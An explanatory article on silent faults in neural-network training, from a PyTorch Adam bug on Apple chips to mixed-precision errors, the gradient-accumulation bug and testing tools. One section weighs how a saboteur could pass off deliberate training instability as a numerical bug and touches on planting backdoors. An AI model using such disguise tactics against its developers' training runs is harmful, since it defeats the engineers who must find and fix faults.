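In *the bug that taught me more about PyTorch than years of using it* (2025), machine learning researcher Elana Simon describes encountering this fault while training a sparse autoencoder on a MacBook. The network's encoder turned each input of 384 numbers into 1,536 numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder reconstructed the input from those. The training loss levelled off far above what the same design had reached before.

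Simon spent days changing settings and rewrote the loss function before he checked the weights. The decoder's weights were changing, but the encoder's were identical to their starting values.

The encoder did have gradients, the largest above two million. When Simon replaced Adam with plain gradient descent, the encoder's weights moved, which pointed to Adam. Adam's running average of the encoder's gradients had values up to 196,000, but its running average of the squared gradients was zero everywhere. Under Adam's update rule, these values should have produced steps of about 20 billion, yet the weights had not moved.

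Setting β₂ to 0 removes the effect of averaging and bias correction, making the second average, v, equal to the latest squared gradient. Because v still stayed at zero, averaging and bias correction were probably not the cause.

Simon then tried 64-bit numbers, and the encoder began to train. PyTorch does not support 64-bit numbers on Apple's graphics chips, so Simon had also moved the work to the main processor. The encoder trained there with the original 32-bit numbers too, which showed that the change of processor had fixed the problem, rather than a reduction in rounding error.

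To find out why the decoder trained on the same chip, Simon compared the properties of the two weight tensors and found that only the encoder's was non-contiguous. The program had initialised the encoder as a copy of the decoder's transpose, and PyTorch's copying function preserves strides. Adam creates its two averages with the same layout as the weight, so they were non-contiguous too. The encoder's weights updated once Simon had rearranged them into contiguous memory.

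Testing Adam's operations one at a time on non-contiguous tensors showed that `lerp_` and `mul_` worked, but `addcmul_` and `addcdiv_` left their targets unchanged. Simon repeated the test on a tensor with nonzero initial values, because with a tensor of zeros, an operation that writes nothing looks the same as one that writes zeros. The broken operations also took more than twice as long on non-contiguous tensors as on contiguous ones, so the chip was evidently calculating something.

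Before an operation runs on an Apple graphics chip, PyTorch wraps its tensors in an object called a Placeholder, which makes a contiguous copy of any tensor that needs one. This is harmless for inputs, but when an output was copied, the operation wrote its result to the copy and had to copy it back to the original tensor itself. The code for `mul_` did so, but the code for `addcmul_` and `addcdiv_` did not, so their results stayed in the copy.

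On its own, the failure of `addcmul_` would have made the encoder's weights explode at the first step. But `addcdiv_` also failed, so the weights stayed at their starting values, which hid the `addcmul_` failure. The decoder adapted to the fixed encoder, and the loss fell for a while and then levelled off, as it does with a badly chosen learning rate.

This was a fault in the library. An Apple engineer had already fixed it in PyTorch 2.4 by adding the missing copy, but Simon still had the fault because other packages in the project kept him on version 2.2.1. A volunteer in *MPS working group?*, a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, also mentions a bug report about wrong results from addcdiv on non-contiguous tensors (MPS is Apple's library of routines for its graphics chips).

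People who can't upgrade can make the weights contiguous when they initialise the model, as Simon recommends. Doing this partway through a run could make matters worse unless they also create a new optimiser, because Adam creates its averages at a weight's first step and keeps their layout from then on. On an affected version, making only the weight contiguous would repair the final write but leave v non-contiguous and stuck at zero, so the next step should be enormous.

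Apple's macOS 15 added direct support for non-contiguous tensors, which avoids the problem. Simon found that on older systems, operations that fill a tensor with random numbers still had the fault as of PyTorch 2.10, and submitted a fix. If such an operation writes nothing, it can leave a layer at all zeros before training starts. An earlier proposal, *Fix random_mps_impl to accept non-contiguous tensors*, had addressed the same operations but had five new failures in automated checks.

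PyTorch's code for Apple chips has had other silent faults. *Gradient error with LeakyRELU/Mish/GELU + .sum() on 1D and scalar tensors* (jtang98, 2024) reports wrong gradients that had been right in earlier versions. In *A small MPS debugging story*, a PyTorch developer traces a problem to a change in the tensor-slicing code that skipped some setup Apple chips need. The Apple code is newer than PyTorch's code for NVIDIA chips and fewer people train models with it, so these cases are weak evidence about how often such faults occur on the machines used to train large models.

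### Weights the optimiser never receives

Simon's first guess, a mistake in the training script, was a sensible one. Several ordinary mistakes leave weights just as frozen.

A PyTorch optimiser updates only the weights the user gave it when creating it, so three user errors can stop weights from updating. If the user adds a new output layer after creating the optimiser, the layer takes part in the forward pass and receives gradients, but the optimiser does not update it. Keeping layers in an ordinary Python list has the same effect, because PyTorch does not search such lists when it collects a model's weights. If the user replaces a weight with a new tensor, the optimiser keeps updating the old one.

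A weight can also be on the optimiser's list but have no gradient, for example because the user disconnected it from the loss by mistake. PyTorch's Adam skips such weights without a warning, which is reasonable because people who adapt an existing model often freeze most of its layers on purpose. Keras prints a warning if some trainable weights have no gradient, which catches the accidental cases.

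Keras users can run into a different problem when they freeze a layer, train the rest of the model, and then unfreeze the layer for a second stage. Users are supposed to compile the model again after such a change. If they forget, the layer can stay frozen throughout the second stage.

Library faults are sometimes impossible to distinguish from user errors. In a reply on Apple's developer forum, a user running TensorFlow 2.8 on an Intel iMac wrote that Adam did not work and that plain gradient descent ran without improving the loss. Adam's error message shows that TensorFlow called a routine that the installed Apple software did not provide, so the two were incompatible. This incompatibility could also have stalled the loss under gradient descent, but so could a bad learning rate, and the user gave too little detail to determine the cause.

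In JAX, arrays cannot change in place. Optax, a widely used optimiser library for JAX, therefore returns the changes to the weights and the new averages as separate values, and the user's training loop has to apply the changes and store the averages. If the loop calculates the changes but keeps using the old weights, the model does not train.

Forgetting to store the averages is harder to notice because the loss will usually still fall, although the user is no longer really running Adam. Every step is then computed as a first step, with m̂ = g and √v̂ = |g|, so each weight moves up or down by η regardless of its gradient's size. This is also a user error, and the closest JAX equivalent of Simon's fault, because the program calculates the right values and then discards them.

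### Skipped steps and learning rates of zero

PyTorch sometimes skips an update by design. Mixed-precision training does much of its arithmetic in 16-bit numbers, in which very small gradients round to zero. To prevent this, PyTorch's gradient scaler multiplies the loss by a factor, initially 65,536, and divides the gradients by the same factor before the update. If any gradient is infinite or NaN, the scaler skips the step for every weight the optimiser handles and halves the factor.

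A few skipped steps at the start of a run are normal. When a step is skipped, PyTorch's fused Adam subtracts the 1 it added to the step count t, so that the skip doesn't disturb the bias correction. But if one layer produces a NaN on every batch, the scaler skips every step and the whole model stops updating without an error message. The scaler is working as designed, and the fault is in whatever produces the NaN. Optax has a comparable wrapper that ignores infinite and NaN updates, but only up to a user-set number of consecutive failures. After that it applies them, and the damage becomes obvious.

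A learning rate of zero also stops the weights from updating. PyTorch's Adam rejects negative learning rates but accepts 0, which has legitimate uses. Many schedules start at 0 and raise the rate gradually, so a user who creates such a schedule but never advances it trains at 0 for the whole run. Others lower the rate to 0 over a planned number of steps. If the schedule is set for 1,000 steps and the run lasts 10,000, the weights don't change during the last 9,000.

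Advancing a schedule too often has a similar result. Suppose a schedule should divide the learning rate by 10 after every 30 passes through the data, but the loop advances it after every batch. With 938 batches per pass, as in PyTorch's beginner tutorial, the schedule makes 31 of these cuts during the first pass, which lowers the rate from 0.001 to 10⁻³⁴. Subtracting such a small step from a typical 32-bit weight leaves the weight unchanged. These scheduling mistakes are user errors too, since the optimiser applies exactly the rate it is given.

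### State lost when a run resumes

For training to resume properly, a checkpoint must contain Adam's two averages and step count as well as the weights. A script that saves only the weights restarts Adam from zero, so the first step moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by the full η. Kingma and Ba expect m̂ to be small compared with √v̂ late in training, because the gradients mostly cancel. If the ratio was 0.1 before the interruption, the first step afterwards is ten times too large.

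Losing only part of the state causes different errors. Suppose g has been 0.1 for a long time, so that m = 0.1, v = 0.01 and the correct step is 0.001. If only the step count resets, the bias correction multiplies m by 10 and v by 1,000, and the next step is about 0.0003. If only the averages are lost, the new averages get almost no correction and the next step is about 0.003. These errors fade as the averages and the correction settle, and they are easy to mistake for the ordinary disturbance of a restart.

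Restoring an optimiser's full state can also stop the weights from updating, because PyTorch saves the learning rate with that state. A user extending a finished run may create an optimiser with a rate of 0.001 and then load the old checkpoint into it. If the old schedule ended at 0, loading the checkpoint replaces 0.001 with 0, and the weights don't change until the user sets the rate again.

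## Faults that make training unstable or silently wrong

Training can go wrong even when every update reaches the weights. Using 16-bit numbers speeds up training, but their limited range and precision mean that values can overflow, round to zero or lose digits that matter. Training can also go wrong silently when code averages losses incorrectly or a kernel corrupts a few gradients.

### Number formats

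A floating-point number works like scientific notation in binary. Its exponent bits determine its range (how large or small it can be), and its fraction bits determine its precision (how many significant digits it keeps). Float32 has 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, float16 has 5 and 10, and bfloat16 has 8 and 7.

| Format | Largest number | Smallest positive number at full precision | Gap between 1 and the next number |
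|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| float16 | 65,504 | 0.000061 | 0.00098 |
| bfloat16 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.0078 |

Float16 can also hold smaller numbers at lower precision, down to about 0.00000006 (2⁻²⁴). Bfloat16 has float32's range but keeps only two or three significant digits. A bfloat16 counter that repeatedly adds 1 gets stuck at 256, because the next number it can store is 258 and 257 rounds back to 256.

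Developers accept these limits because 16-bit numbers take half the memory and chips process them faster. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017) showed that networks could do most of their arithmetic in float16 and still match float32 accuracy if a few sensitive steps stayed in float32.

### Overflow in softmax

Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by replacing each score x with exp(x) and dividing by the total. If a score is 12, exp(12) is about 162,755, which exceeds float16's maximum of 65,504, so the computer stores infinity. Dividing infinity by infinity then gives NaN, which can spread through the rest of the network.

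The standard fix is to subtract the largest score from every score before taking exponentials. Scores of 12 and 10 become 0 and −2, whose exponentials are 1 and about 0.135, and the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. The subtraction doesn't change the probabilities, because it divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number.

Overflow accounted for 46.8% of the numerical instability errors that *DeepStability* (2022) catalogued in deep learning software, and loss of precision for 34.1%. Keras continued training even after the loss had become NaN. *An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection* (Rathnasuriya, Majoju and colleagues, 2025) reports that CPUs set a flag when a calculation goes wrong in this way but GPUs have no such flags, so developers have to write the checks themselves.

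### Gradients that round to zero

A gradient of 10⁻⁸ is too small for float16 and rounds to zero. Loss scaling, which PyTorch's gradient scaler performs, prevents this by multiplying the loss, and therefore the gradient, by a large factor. With the scaler's initial factor of 65,536, the gradient becomes about 0.00066, which float16 can store. The program then converts the gradient to float32 before dividing it by the factor.

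Narang and colleagues trained the object detector SSD in float32, and it scored 76.9%. In mixed precision, training diverged without loss scaling. With the loss multiplied by only 8, the model trained successfully and scored 77.1%, so the gradients just below the smallest value float16 can represent must have mattered.

No single loss-scaling factor suits every network. In a demonstration in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), more than a third of the first layer's gradients were still zero at a factor of 65,536, which is already large enough to make a gradient of 1 overflow. Frameworks therefore adjust the factor during training, lowering it after an overflow and raising it again after enough steps without one. Bfloat16 normally needs no loss scaling because it has a wider range. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter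 language model, had repeated loss explosions in float16 and reduced them by switching to bfloat16 and clipping gradients.

### Updates that round away

Adam's ε of 10⁻⁸ also rounds to zero in float16. Suppose a program keeps all of Adam's values in float16 and a weight's first gradient is 0.001. The average gradient m becomes 0.0001, which float16 can hold. The average squared gradient v should become 10⁻⁹, but it rounds to zero. With both v and ε at zero, Adam divides 0.0001 by zero and the weight becomes infinite. A weight with a gradient of zero, which Adam would normally leave unchanged, becomes NaN because Adam computes 0/0.

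Low precision can cause errors even when every value is within range. Suppose a bfloat16 weight is 1 and Adam subtracts 0.001 at each step. The next number below 1 in bfloat16 is about 0.996, so 0.999 rounds back to 1. After 1,000 identical steps the weight should be 0, but it's still 1.

Developers avoid both problems by keeping Adam's averages and a master copy of the weights in float32. The optimiser updates the master copy, and the forward and backward passes use a 16-bit version of it. When Narang and colleagues updated float16 weights directly in a Mandarin speech model, its accuracy fell by 80% in relative terms.

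Some faults don't show up so clearly in the loss. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) tested a setup in which AdamW, a variant of Adam, updated bfloat16 weights directly with a learning rate of 0.000005. The loss looked normal, even though 92% of the sampled weights that a step should have changed kept their old values. The remaining weights were probably enough to keep the loss falling.

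Some developers omit the master copy to save memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as often acceptable for short fine-tuning runs with large learning rates, where each update is large enough not to be rounded away.

### The gradient-accumulation error

Large batches may not fit in a chip's memory. With gradient accumulation, the program splits a batch into micro-batches, adds up their gradients, and updates the weights once at the end. The result should match training on the full batch, apart from rounding.

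In October 2024 it turned out that Hugging Face's transformers library and many other training programs computed the loss incorrectly when training language models with gradient accumulation. They calculated the mean loss per token within each micro-batch and then averaged those means, although micro-batches can contain different numbers of tokens. Suppose one micro-batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0 and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0. The average of the two means is 1.5, but the correct mean is (10 × 2.0 + 90 × 1.0) / 100 = 1.1. The error gave each token in the short micro-batch five times its proper influence on the gradient and each token in the long one just over half.

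The cause was a default loss function, included with each model for convenience, that returned a mean. The training loop used it without accounting for the number of tokens in the other micro-batches. *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (Hugging Face, 2024) says the issue had been in the library "for some time". Hugging Face published a fix within 24 hours of hearing about it. The fix adds up the losses, then divides by the total number of tokens.

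If every micro-batch has the same number of counted tokens, the two calculations agree, so the error would not have affected runs on text cut into equal blocks. Daniel and Michael, who develop the fine-tuning software Unsloth, therefore overstated the problem when they wrote in *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) that it harmed everyone's training runs, including those on many chips. The damage to finished models is unknown.

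Keras previously had the same error in its loss reporting. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) describes how Keras reported a loss of 9.5 instead of 9.67 for a batch of two examples with a mean loss of 10 and a batch of one with a loss of 9. That error affected only the displayed loss, whereas the one in transformers changed the gradients.

### Faults in large training runs

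BLOOM's switch to bfloat16 introduced a different problem, a bug in the bfloat16 optimiser of its training software, DeepSpeed. When a model is too large for one chip, engineers split most of its layers across several chips but keep a full copy of small ones, such as normalisation layers, on each chip. These copies should stay identical, but the faulty optimiser clipped their gradients on only the first chip, so they diverged.

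The loss and accuracy looked normal. BLOOM's developers found the fault after 10 days, while investigating something else, and needed 9 more days to merge the copies and limit the damage. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model and merged the diverged weights, the test loss was 2.7% higher after 2,000 steps and 4.7% higher after 4,000. They didn't have the resources to train longer, so the eventual effect on a model of BLOOM's size is uncertain.

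*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in a ByteDance training run on about a thousand chips. A kernel that computed gradients for the model's token table had a race condition, meaning its result depended on which of several parallel operations finished first. This occasionally corrupted a few rows of the table. The loss, which was above 4, first differed from that of a correct run by about 0.00001. Engineers received an alert after more than 3,000 steps and spent five days changing settings and swapping kernels without finding the cause.

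Loading a model can introduce errors too. Wen and colleagues found that one framework transposed weight matrices in all 32 experts (specialised sub-networks) of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as it loaded the model. The matrices were square, so transposing them did not change their dimensions, which therefore could not reveal the error. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell and the run passed the test for stable training. Someone who had not seen a correct run of that model might not have known that 17.08 was wrong.

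### The XLA compiler fault

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain about poor answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces some of these answers to a fault in XLA, the compiler that turns code into instructions for TPUs, Google's AI chips. The fault affected inference (running finished models) and did not change any weights.

The fault began with a precision mismatch. Claude's next-token probabilities were in bfloat16, but the compiler ran some operations in float32 for speed. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.401 and 0.400. Both round to the same bfloat16 number, while float32 keeps them in order, so two parts of the program can rank them differently. In Claude, such differences sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. Anthropic had noticed the symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround.

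In late August 2025 its engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate compiler bug. To choose a token, the program used a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable ones, and for some batch sizes and model configurations the compiled method returned completely wrong results.

Anthropic reversed the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It did the same for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though engineers never reproduced the bug there. The bug's behaviour could change when they turned on debugging tools, and the same prompt might work once and then fail. Anthropic's standard evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company switched to the exact method and moved some operations to float32,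 which slightly reduced speed.

Compiler faults can also damage training. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* describes a bug that stopped the language model OLMo from converging. Jiang and colleagues studied another case, in which PyTorch's compiler did not detect that a program had run a forward pass without a backward pass. The compiler then reused the wrong compiled code, and the model stopped updating.

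### The disputed softmax failure on Apple's M5 Max

In 2026 a user reported on Apple's developer forum that softmax produced NaN on the M5 Max chip in both bfloat16 and float16, but not in float32. The thread, *MPS bf16 softmax produces NaN on M5 Max (regression from M4)*, concerns software that generates images, so this was another inference problem. The user said that even subtracting the maximum from a row of identical numbers gave NaN instead of zeros, and attributed the fault to Apple's kernels.

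An Apple engineer ran the same test on an M5 Max and got correct results in all three formats. The engineer could produce NaN in two situations, both involving masks. An attention layer masks a position by giving it an extremely negative score, so that its probability is practically zero. To prevent overflow, the layer also subtracts the highest score in each row from every score in that row. If every score is −∞, it subtracts −∞ from −∞, which gives NaN. The same thing happens in float16 when a program uses −1,000,000,000 as its mask value, because that number becomes −∞ in float16.

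The second explanation fits the float16 failures and explains why float32 seemed to fix them. It does not fit the bfloat16 failures, because bfloat16 can store −1,000,000,000. Rows of true −∞ would fail in bfloat16, but they would also fail in float32. The cause of the bfloat16 failures is therefore still unknown, and there isn't enough evidence to blame the chip or Apple's kernels.

### How common silent faults are

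Several research groups have counted silent faults. *Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs* (Chen and colleagues, 2022) examined 250 fixed bugs from each of four frameworks. The share in the table is the figure Wen and colleagues cite from this paper.

| Study | What it examined | Wrong results without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 1,000 fixed bugs in TensorFlow, PyTorch, MXNet and DL4J | 24.3% |
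| Tambon and colleagues | 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras in TensorFlow | 77 reproducible silent bugs (6.6%) |
| *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* | 1,582 reports of bugs in PyTorch's compiler | 253 (16%), of which 116 had a confirmed and known cause |
| Rathnasuriya and colleagues | 397 numerical bugs in programs for graphics chips | 45.1% |
| Wen and colleagues | 61 problems with five models in three frameworks | 32 (52%) |

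The percentages differ so much partly because the researchers found the bugs in different ways. Bug reports include only the silent faults that somebody noticed and demonstrated, so 6.6% is probably too low. Wen and colleagues compared each part of training with a trusted reference, which can reveal faults nobody has reported. But they tested newly released models whose supporting code was also new, so 52% is probably too high for mature software. At least 16 of the 32 silent problems they found were in runs that passed the tests for stable training.

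About a fifth of the silent bugs in Keras were trivial and only displayed wrong information, such as an extremely long progress bar. Others changed the model. In one, a user set Adam's learning rate to 0 partway through training, but a weight still changed from 0.9 to 0.005.

Jiang and colleagues collected 88 silent training errors. Of these, 32% came from users' code, 32% from frameworks, 12% each from mathematical operations and hardware, and 8% from compilers.

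Most of the evidence on how long silent faults last comes from single cases, such as the BLOOM fault that lasted 10 days. Once engineers at ByteDance suspected a fault, finding its cause by hand could take from four hours (for a model that sent tokens to the wrong components) to 14 days (for a faulty chip).

### Whether an attacker could imitate these faults

Nobody has documented an attacker successfully passing off deliberate instability as a numerical bug, but accidental cases make it plausible. BLOOM's gradient clipping was broken for 10 days without a visible change in the loss. The former intern's colleagues at ByteDance allege that the intern changed gradient clipping, among other things. A saboteur who made a similar change could expect colleagues to look first at the learning rate, the data or the hardware.

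It is also easy to find an innocent explanation when training is unstable or silently wrong. Zhou and colleagues note that many different faults can cause the same symptom. They also identified 21 machines at ByteDance that silently corrupted results after passing the manufacturers' health checks.

An attacker would still have trouble passing off sabotage as an ordinary bug. A clean installation of the same version should reproduce a genuine bug in a published framework, but not a secret edit to one team's copy. But failures caused by race conditions or faulty chips may not recur on demand, so a failure that vanishes after reinstallation is not proof of sabotage. And if an attacker persuaded the framework's maintainers to accept a plausible mistake, everyone would be able to reproduce it. Investigators would then have to judge intent from the history of the change and the person who submitted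 it, because the numerical error would look the same whether or not it was deliberate.

Unstable training is more useful for sabotage than for a backdoor. Someone planting a backdoor wants the owner to finish training and deploy the model, but a loss that explodes or becomes NaN gives the owner a reason to investigate, which might expose the change.

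## Testing training code for silent faults

Simon spent days on the frozen encoder before comparing its weights with their starting values, which requires only one training step. Other tests for silent faults take from a second to as long as the training run.

### Checking that weights change

The simplest test copies the weights, runs one training step and checks for any that haven't changed. It catches layers that the model never uses, weights missing from the optimiser's list and learning rates of zero. If a weight has a sizeable gradient but doesn't change, as in Simon's encoder, the fault is probably in the optimiser.

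The test can't show whether the weights moved correctly, because every weight still moves when the update rule has a reversed sign or the loss is badly averaged. It can also raise false alarms. Some designs deliberately start a layer at zero, so the weights behind it get no gradient at the first step. *torchtest2*, a library of 18 quick checks for PyTorch models, therefore gives only a warning when an unchanged weight has a zero gradient.

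The library's developer planted 17 kinds of silent fault in 103 healthy models and counted an alarm only if the healthy version of the same model had not triggered one. The table compares the library with two simpler tests. One is an older library that checks for weight changes and invalid outputs after one step. The other trains on a single batch for up to 100 steps and checks whether the loss falls by at least 10%.

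| Planted fault | Weight change | Single batch | *torchtest2* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A layer is never used | 82% | 0% | 96% |
| The optimiser lacks the last layer's weights | 82% | 5% | 96% |
| The learning rate is zero | 82% | 89% | 96% |
| The gradients are NaN | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| A layer that should be frozen still trains | 0% | 0% | 89% |
| The model ignores its attention mask | 0% | 0% | 93% |

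On 191 further models, from designs not used in developing the library, *torchtest2* detected 78% of planted faults, the weight-change library 40% and the single-batch test 22%. The weight-change library also failed 24% of the healthy models, compared with 6% for *torchtest2* and none for the single-batch test. Some of those 6% had real problems. For instance, three language models ignored the mask that marks padding, so filler tokens could change their predictions.

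### Fitting a single batch

A working model should be able to memorise one small batch, so many engineers train on the same few examples repeatedly and check that the loss drops close to zero. This check catches faults that stop learning altogether, but it tends to miss faults in part of a model because the other layers can compensate, as Simon's decoder did.

The loss can also look normal while part of the model is broken. In one of the test programs for *torchtest2*, a weight that controlled random noise became NaN after a few updates. The program replaced the resulting invalid values before they reached the output, so training continued without the noise and the loss stayed finite. The single-batch test missed this fault, but *torchtest2* found it by checking the gradients at every step.

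These tests are fast enough to run after every code change. The full set of checks took a median of one second per model, about nine times as long as the first training step. For a version of the language model GPT-2 with 91 million weights, the checks took six seconds.

### Checking gradients by finite differences

Frameworks calculate gradients with rules that somebody had to write for each operation. An engineer can check such a rule by moving a weight slightly in both directions and measuring how the loss L changes:

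gradient ≈ (L(w + h) − L(w − h)) / 2h

Suppose L(w) = w³, w = 2 and h = 0.01. The losses at w + h and w − h are 8.120601 and 7.880599, so the estimated gradient is 0.240002 / 0.02 = 12.0001. The correct gradient is 3w² = 12. If the programmer had forgotten the 3, the code would return 4, and the check would expose the error. One of the 20 realistic faults written to test *torchtest2* was a missing factor of this kind. The tool's finite-difference check caught it, but the weight-change and single-batch tests did not.

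The step h must be small, but if h is too small, rounding ruins the estimate. At w = 2 with h = 10⁻⁸, float32 rounds both w + h and w − h to 2, so the estimated gradient is 0. Engineers therefore usually run the check in 64-bit numbers. The check can also raise false alarms where a function has a sharp corner. For example, max(0, w) has no single slope at w = 0, where the estimate is 0.5 but PyTorch returns 0.

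The gradient check takes two forward passes per weight, so checking all 670,000 weights of the network in PyTorch's beginner tutorial would take 1.34 million. Engineers normally check single operations or tiny models instead. PyTorch's *test_optim.py* also applies the check to optimisers, for the uncommon case where a user needs gradients through the optimiser's update.

A finite-difference check only tests whether the gradient matches the loss the program computes, so it can't detect an error in the loss itself. The faulty gradient-accumulation code in Hugging Face's library would have passed because its gradients matched the loss it computed, which was averaged incorrectly.

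### Comparing devices and implementations

Running the same step on two kinds of chip can reveal a faulty kernel. Simon narrowed down the cause of the frozen encoder by moving the work to the CPU. The results rarely match exactly, so the engineer has to decide how large a difference to accept.

PyTorch's *test mps*, a file of tests for Apple chips, lists known differences from the main processor. In one entry, 9⁸ came out as 43,046,716 instead of 43,046,721, until macOS 13 fixed it. At that size float32 can store only every fourth whole number, so the closest possible answer is 43,046,720. The result differed from that by the smallest amount the format allows, and a test that accepts ordinary rounding error would not have caught it.

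Tolerances can be too strict or too loose. NVIDIA chips can speed up float32 calculations by rounding the inputs to a shorter format, TF32. Because of this rounding, *torchtest2* wrongly reported that images in the same batch affected each other's results in the LowFormer model. The developer of *torchtest2* added a second comparison without TF32, which removed the false alarm. But three planted faults with effects about as small as the rounding then no longer counted as failures.

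An engineer can also check that a model gives an image the same prediction alone as in a batch with other images. GCViT, a model in the popular timm library, failed this test. It divides each image into windows and is supposed to give each window numbers computed from that window's image. With two images of two windows each, the windows were in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, but the code supplied the numbers in the order 1, 2, 1, 2, so half the windows got data from the wrong image. The outputs, whose average size was 0.21, changed by up to 0.01, and the loss curve would not have revealed the fault.

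Comparing results from two chips cannot reveal mistakes in Python code that runs the same way on both. A second implementation, perhaps in another framework, can expose these mistakes if it does not contain them too. The gradient-accumulation error was in many training programs, so two of them could easily have produced the same wrong result.

*TTrace* tests training spread over many chips by comparing intermediate tensors with those of a trusted reference program. It derives its tolerances from a mathematical bound on rounding error. Comparing only the final loss would be a much weaker test. In one of the paper's examples, the loss and the overall size of the gradients stayed close to the reference for many steps despite a silent fault.

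Comparisons can also locate a compiler fault. In *Debugging story*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, a compiled language model generated a few sensible tokens and then garbage. The developer ran it with only the earlier stages of the compiler enabled and got correct text, which placed the fault in the last stage, Inductor. PyTorch has a tool that cuts a failing program down to a small example, but it failed on this model, leaving thousands of operations to search.

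### Repeating a run exactly

The strictest comparison is to train twice with the same seed and require every bit of the weights to match. This can expose intermittent faults, such as the race condition at ByteDance, which at first changed the loss too little for most tolerances to catch. It can't expose a fault that happens the same way every time, such as the one in Simon's encoder, which would have frozen identically in both runs.

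Graphics chips make exact reruns difficult because they run thousands of calculations at once. When several calculations add to the same total, the order of addition can depend on which finishes first, and this can change the rounding. In training, a difference in the last digit slightly changes the next gradient, and the two runs drift further apart with each update. After thousands of steps, an engineer can no longer tell from the size of the gap whether rounding or a fault caused it.

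A second full run also doubles the compute needed for training. Repeating only a few hundred steps takes less, though a rare fault may not occur in them.

### How PyTorch tests its optimisers

PyTorch generates many tests from templates. A developer writes a test once, and the system produces versions of it for different chips and number formats. Developers can record which combinations to skip.

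Each PyTorch optimiser has a plain version that updates one tensor at a time. Developers compare this version with the published equations by hand, and an automated test checks that the loss on a small problem with 50 weights and 10 biases is lower after 20 steps than at the start. Other tests run the faster versions for seven steps and compare their weights and running averages with those of the plain version. To check resuming, another test copies the weights and optimiser state after ten steps and requires the original and the copy to agree for ten more.

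The 20-step test has a version for non-contiguous tensors, the kind that Adam failed to update on Apple chips. It creates twice as many numbers as it needs and uses every second one. The bug would have frozen all the weights and biases, so the loss after 20 steps would have equalled the starting loss and the test would have failed. If only the weights had been non-contiguous, the biases could have lowered the loss by themselves, and the test would have passed despite the bug.

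The test did not protect users, because PyTorch's *common_optimizers.py* excludes this version on Apple chips for Adam, AdamW and at least five other optimisers. The comment beside Adam's exclusion reads "addcdiv doesn't work for non-contiguous" and cites the bug report that the volunteer in *MPS working group?* was studying. Developers therefore knew about the fault and had set the test suite to ignore it. An older non-contiguous test, in PyTorch's *test optim*, did not name a device for its tensors, so PyTorch put them on the main processor by default, where the operations worked.

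Developers often skip known failures because a test that always fails makes new problems harder to notice. But a user training with Adam had no reason to read the test code, and the optimiser gave no warning. An Apple engineer repaired the operations in version 2.4, but the exclusion was still there in 2.6, so this test would not have caught a recurrence.

The comparison with one of the faster versions did not run on Apple chips either, because it used 64-bit numbers, which PyTorch doesn't support there.

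### Fuzzing framework code

People who write tests by hand tend to choose convenient inputs. A fuzzer automatically generates many inputs, including odd shapes, extreme values and unusual memory layouts. It can detect a crash without a known correct answer, but to detect a silent fault it needs something to compare the result with.

A fuzzer could run `addcdiv_` on random tensors on both the CPU and an Apple chip and compare the results. It would have found the fault with the first non-contiguous target, but would have missed it if it generated only contiguous ones. For automatic differentiation, a fuzzer can compare the framework's gradients with finite differences. It can also check that an operation gives the same output whether or not the framework is recording it for the backward pass.

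Fuzzing a compiler requires whole models as test inputs, but randomly connected operations usually don't form a valid model. For example, two matrices that each have 2 rows and 3 columns can't be multiplied together. NNSmith, a fuzzer that Wen and colleagues cite, generates varied but valid models.

Testing on random models can miss false alarms. The first version of *torchtest2* passed its own tests and a trial on random designs, but then failed 63 of 306 runs on healthy published models, which contained patterns that the random designs lacked. After repairs, it failed 12 of 308.

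Researchers have begun to use language models to find silent faults, as in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*. A language model can read an operation's documentation and write a test for what the operation should do, which random generation can't. The model may misinterpret the documentation, so a person still has to confirm that each reported fault is real.

### Monitoring training with rules

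Tests before training can't detect faults that appear only in the full program, so some tools monitor the training run. *TFCheck* (2019) looked for known symptoms in TensorFlow programs and could log a warning or stop the run. Its small evaluation used four real faulty programs, seven deliberately altered ones and four synthetic examples. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) extended the approach with a catalogue of common mistakes and a rule for detecting each.

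Hand-written rules depend on thresholds that don't suit every model. *torchtest2* compared its own approach with a rule-based monitor that checked 100 training steps for symptoms such as exploding gradients, weights that never change and a loss that doesn't fall. On the 191 unfamiliar models, the monitor found 48% of the planted faults and raised alarms on 13% of the healthy models. The developer set the monitor's thresholds, so established monitors might do better or worse.

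Jiang and colleagues' tool, TrainCheck, infers its rules from healthy runs. It records framework calls and the state of variables such as weights, looks for relationships that hold throughout, and checks new runs against them. For BLOOM, a useful rule would have been that copies of the same normalisation layer stay identical on every chip. A monitor checking this rule could have raised an alarm as soon as the copies differed.

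TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training iteration, according to *torchtest2*. Most of these errors were in distributed training, compilers and frameworks, where tests of the model alone are weakest. TrainCheck mainly requires healthy reference runs. If they all contain the same fault, the tool may learn the faulty behaviour as normal. It can also learn a rule that holds in the reference runs only by coincidence, which then causes a false alarm in a legitimate new run.

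### Why dormant backdoors pass

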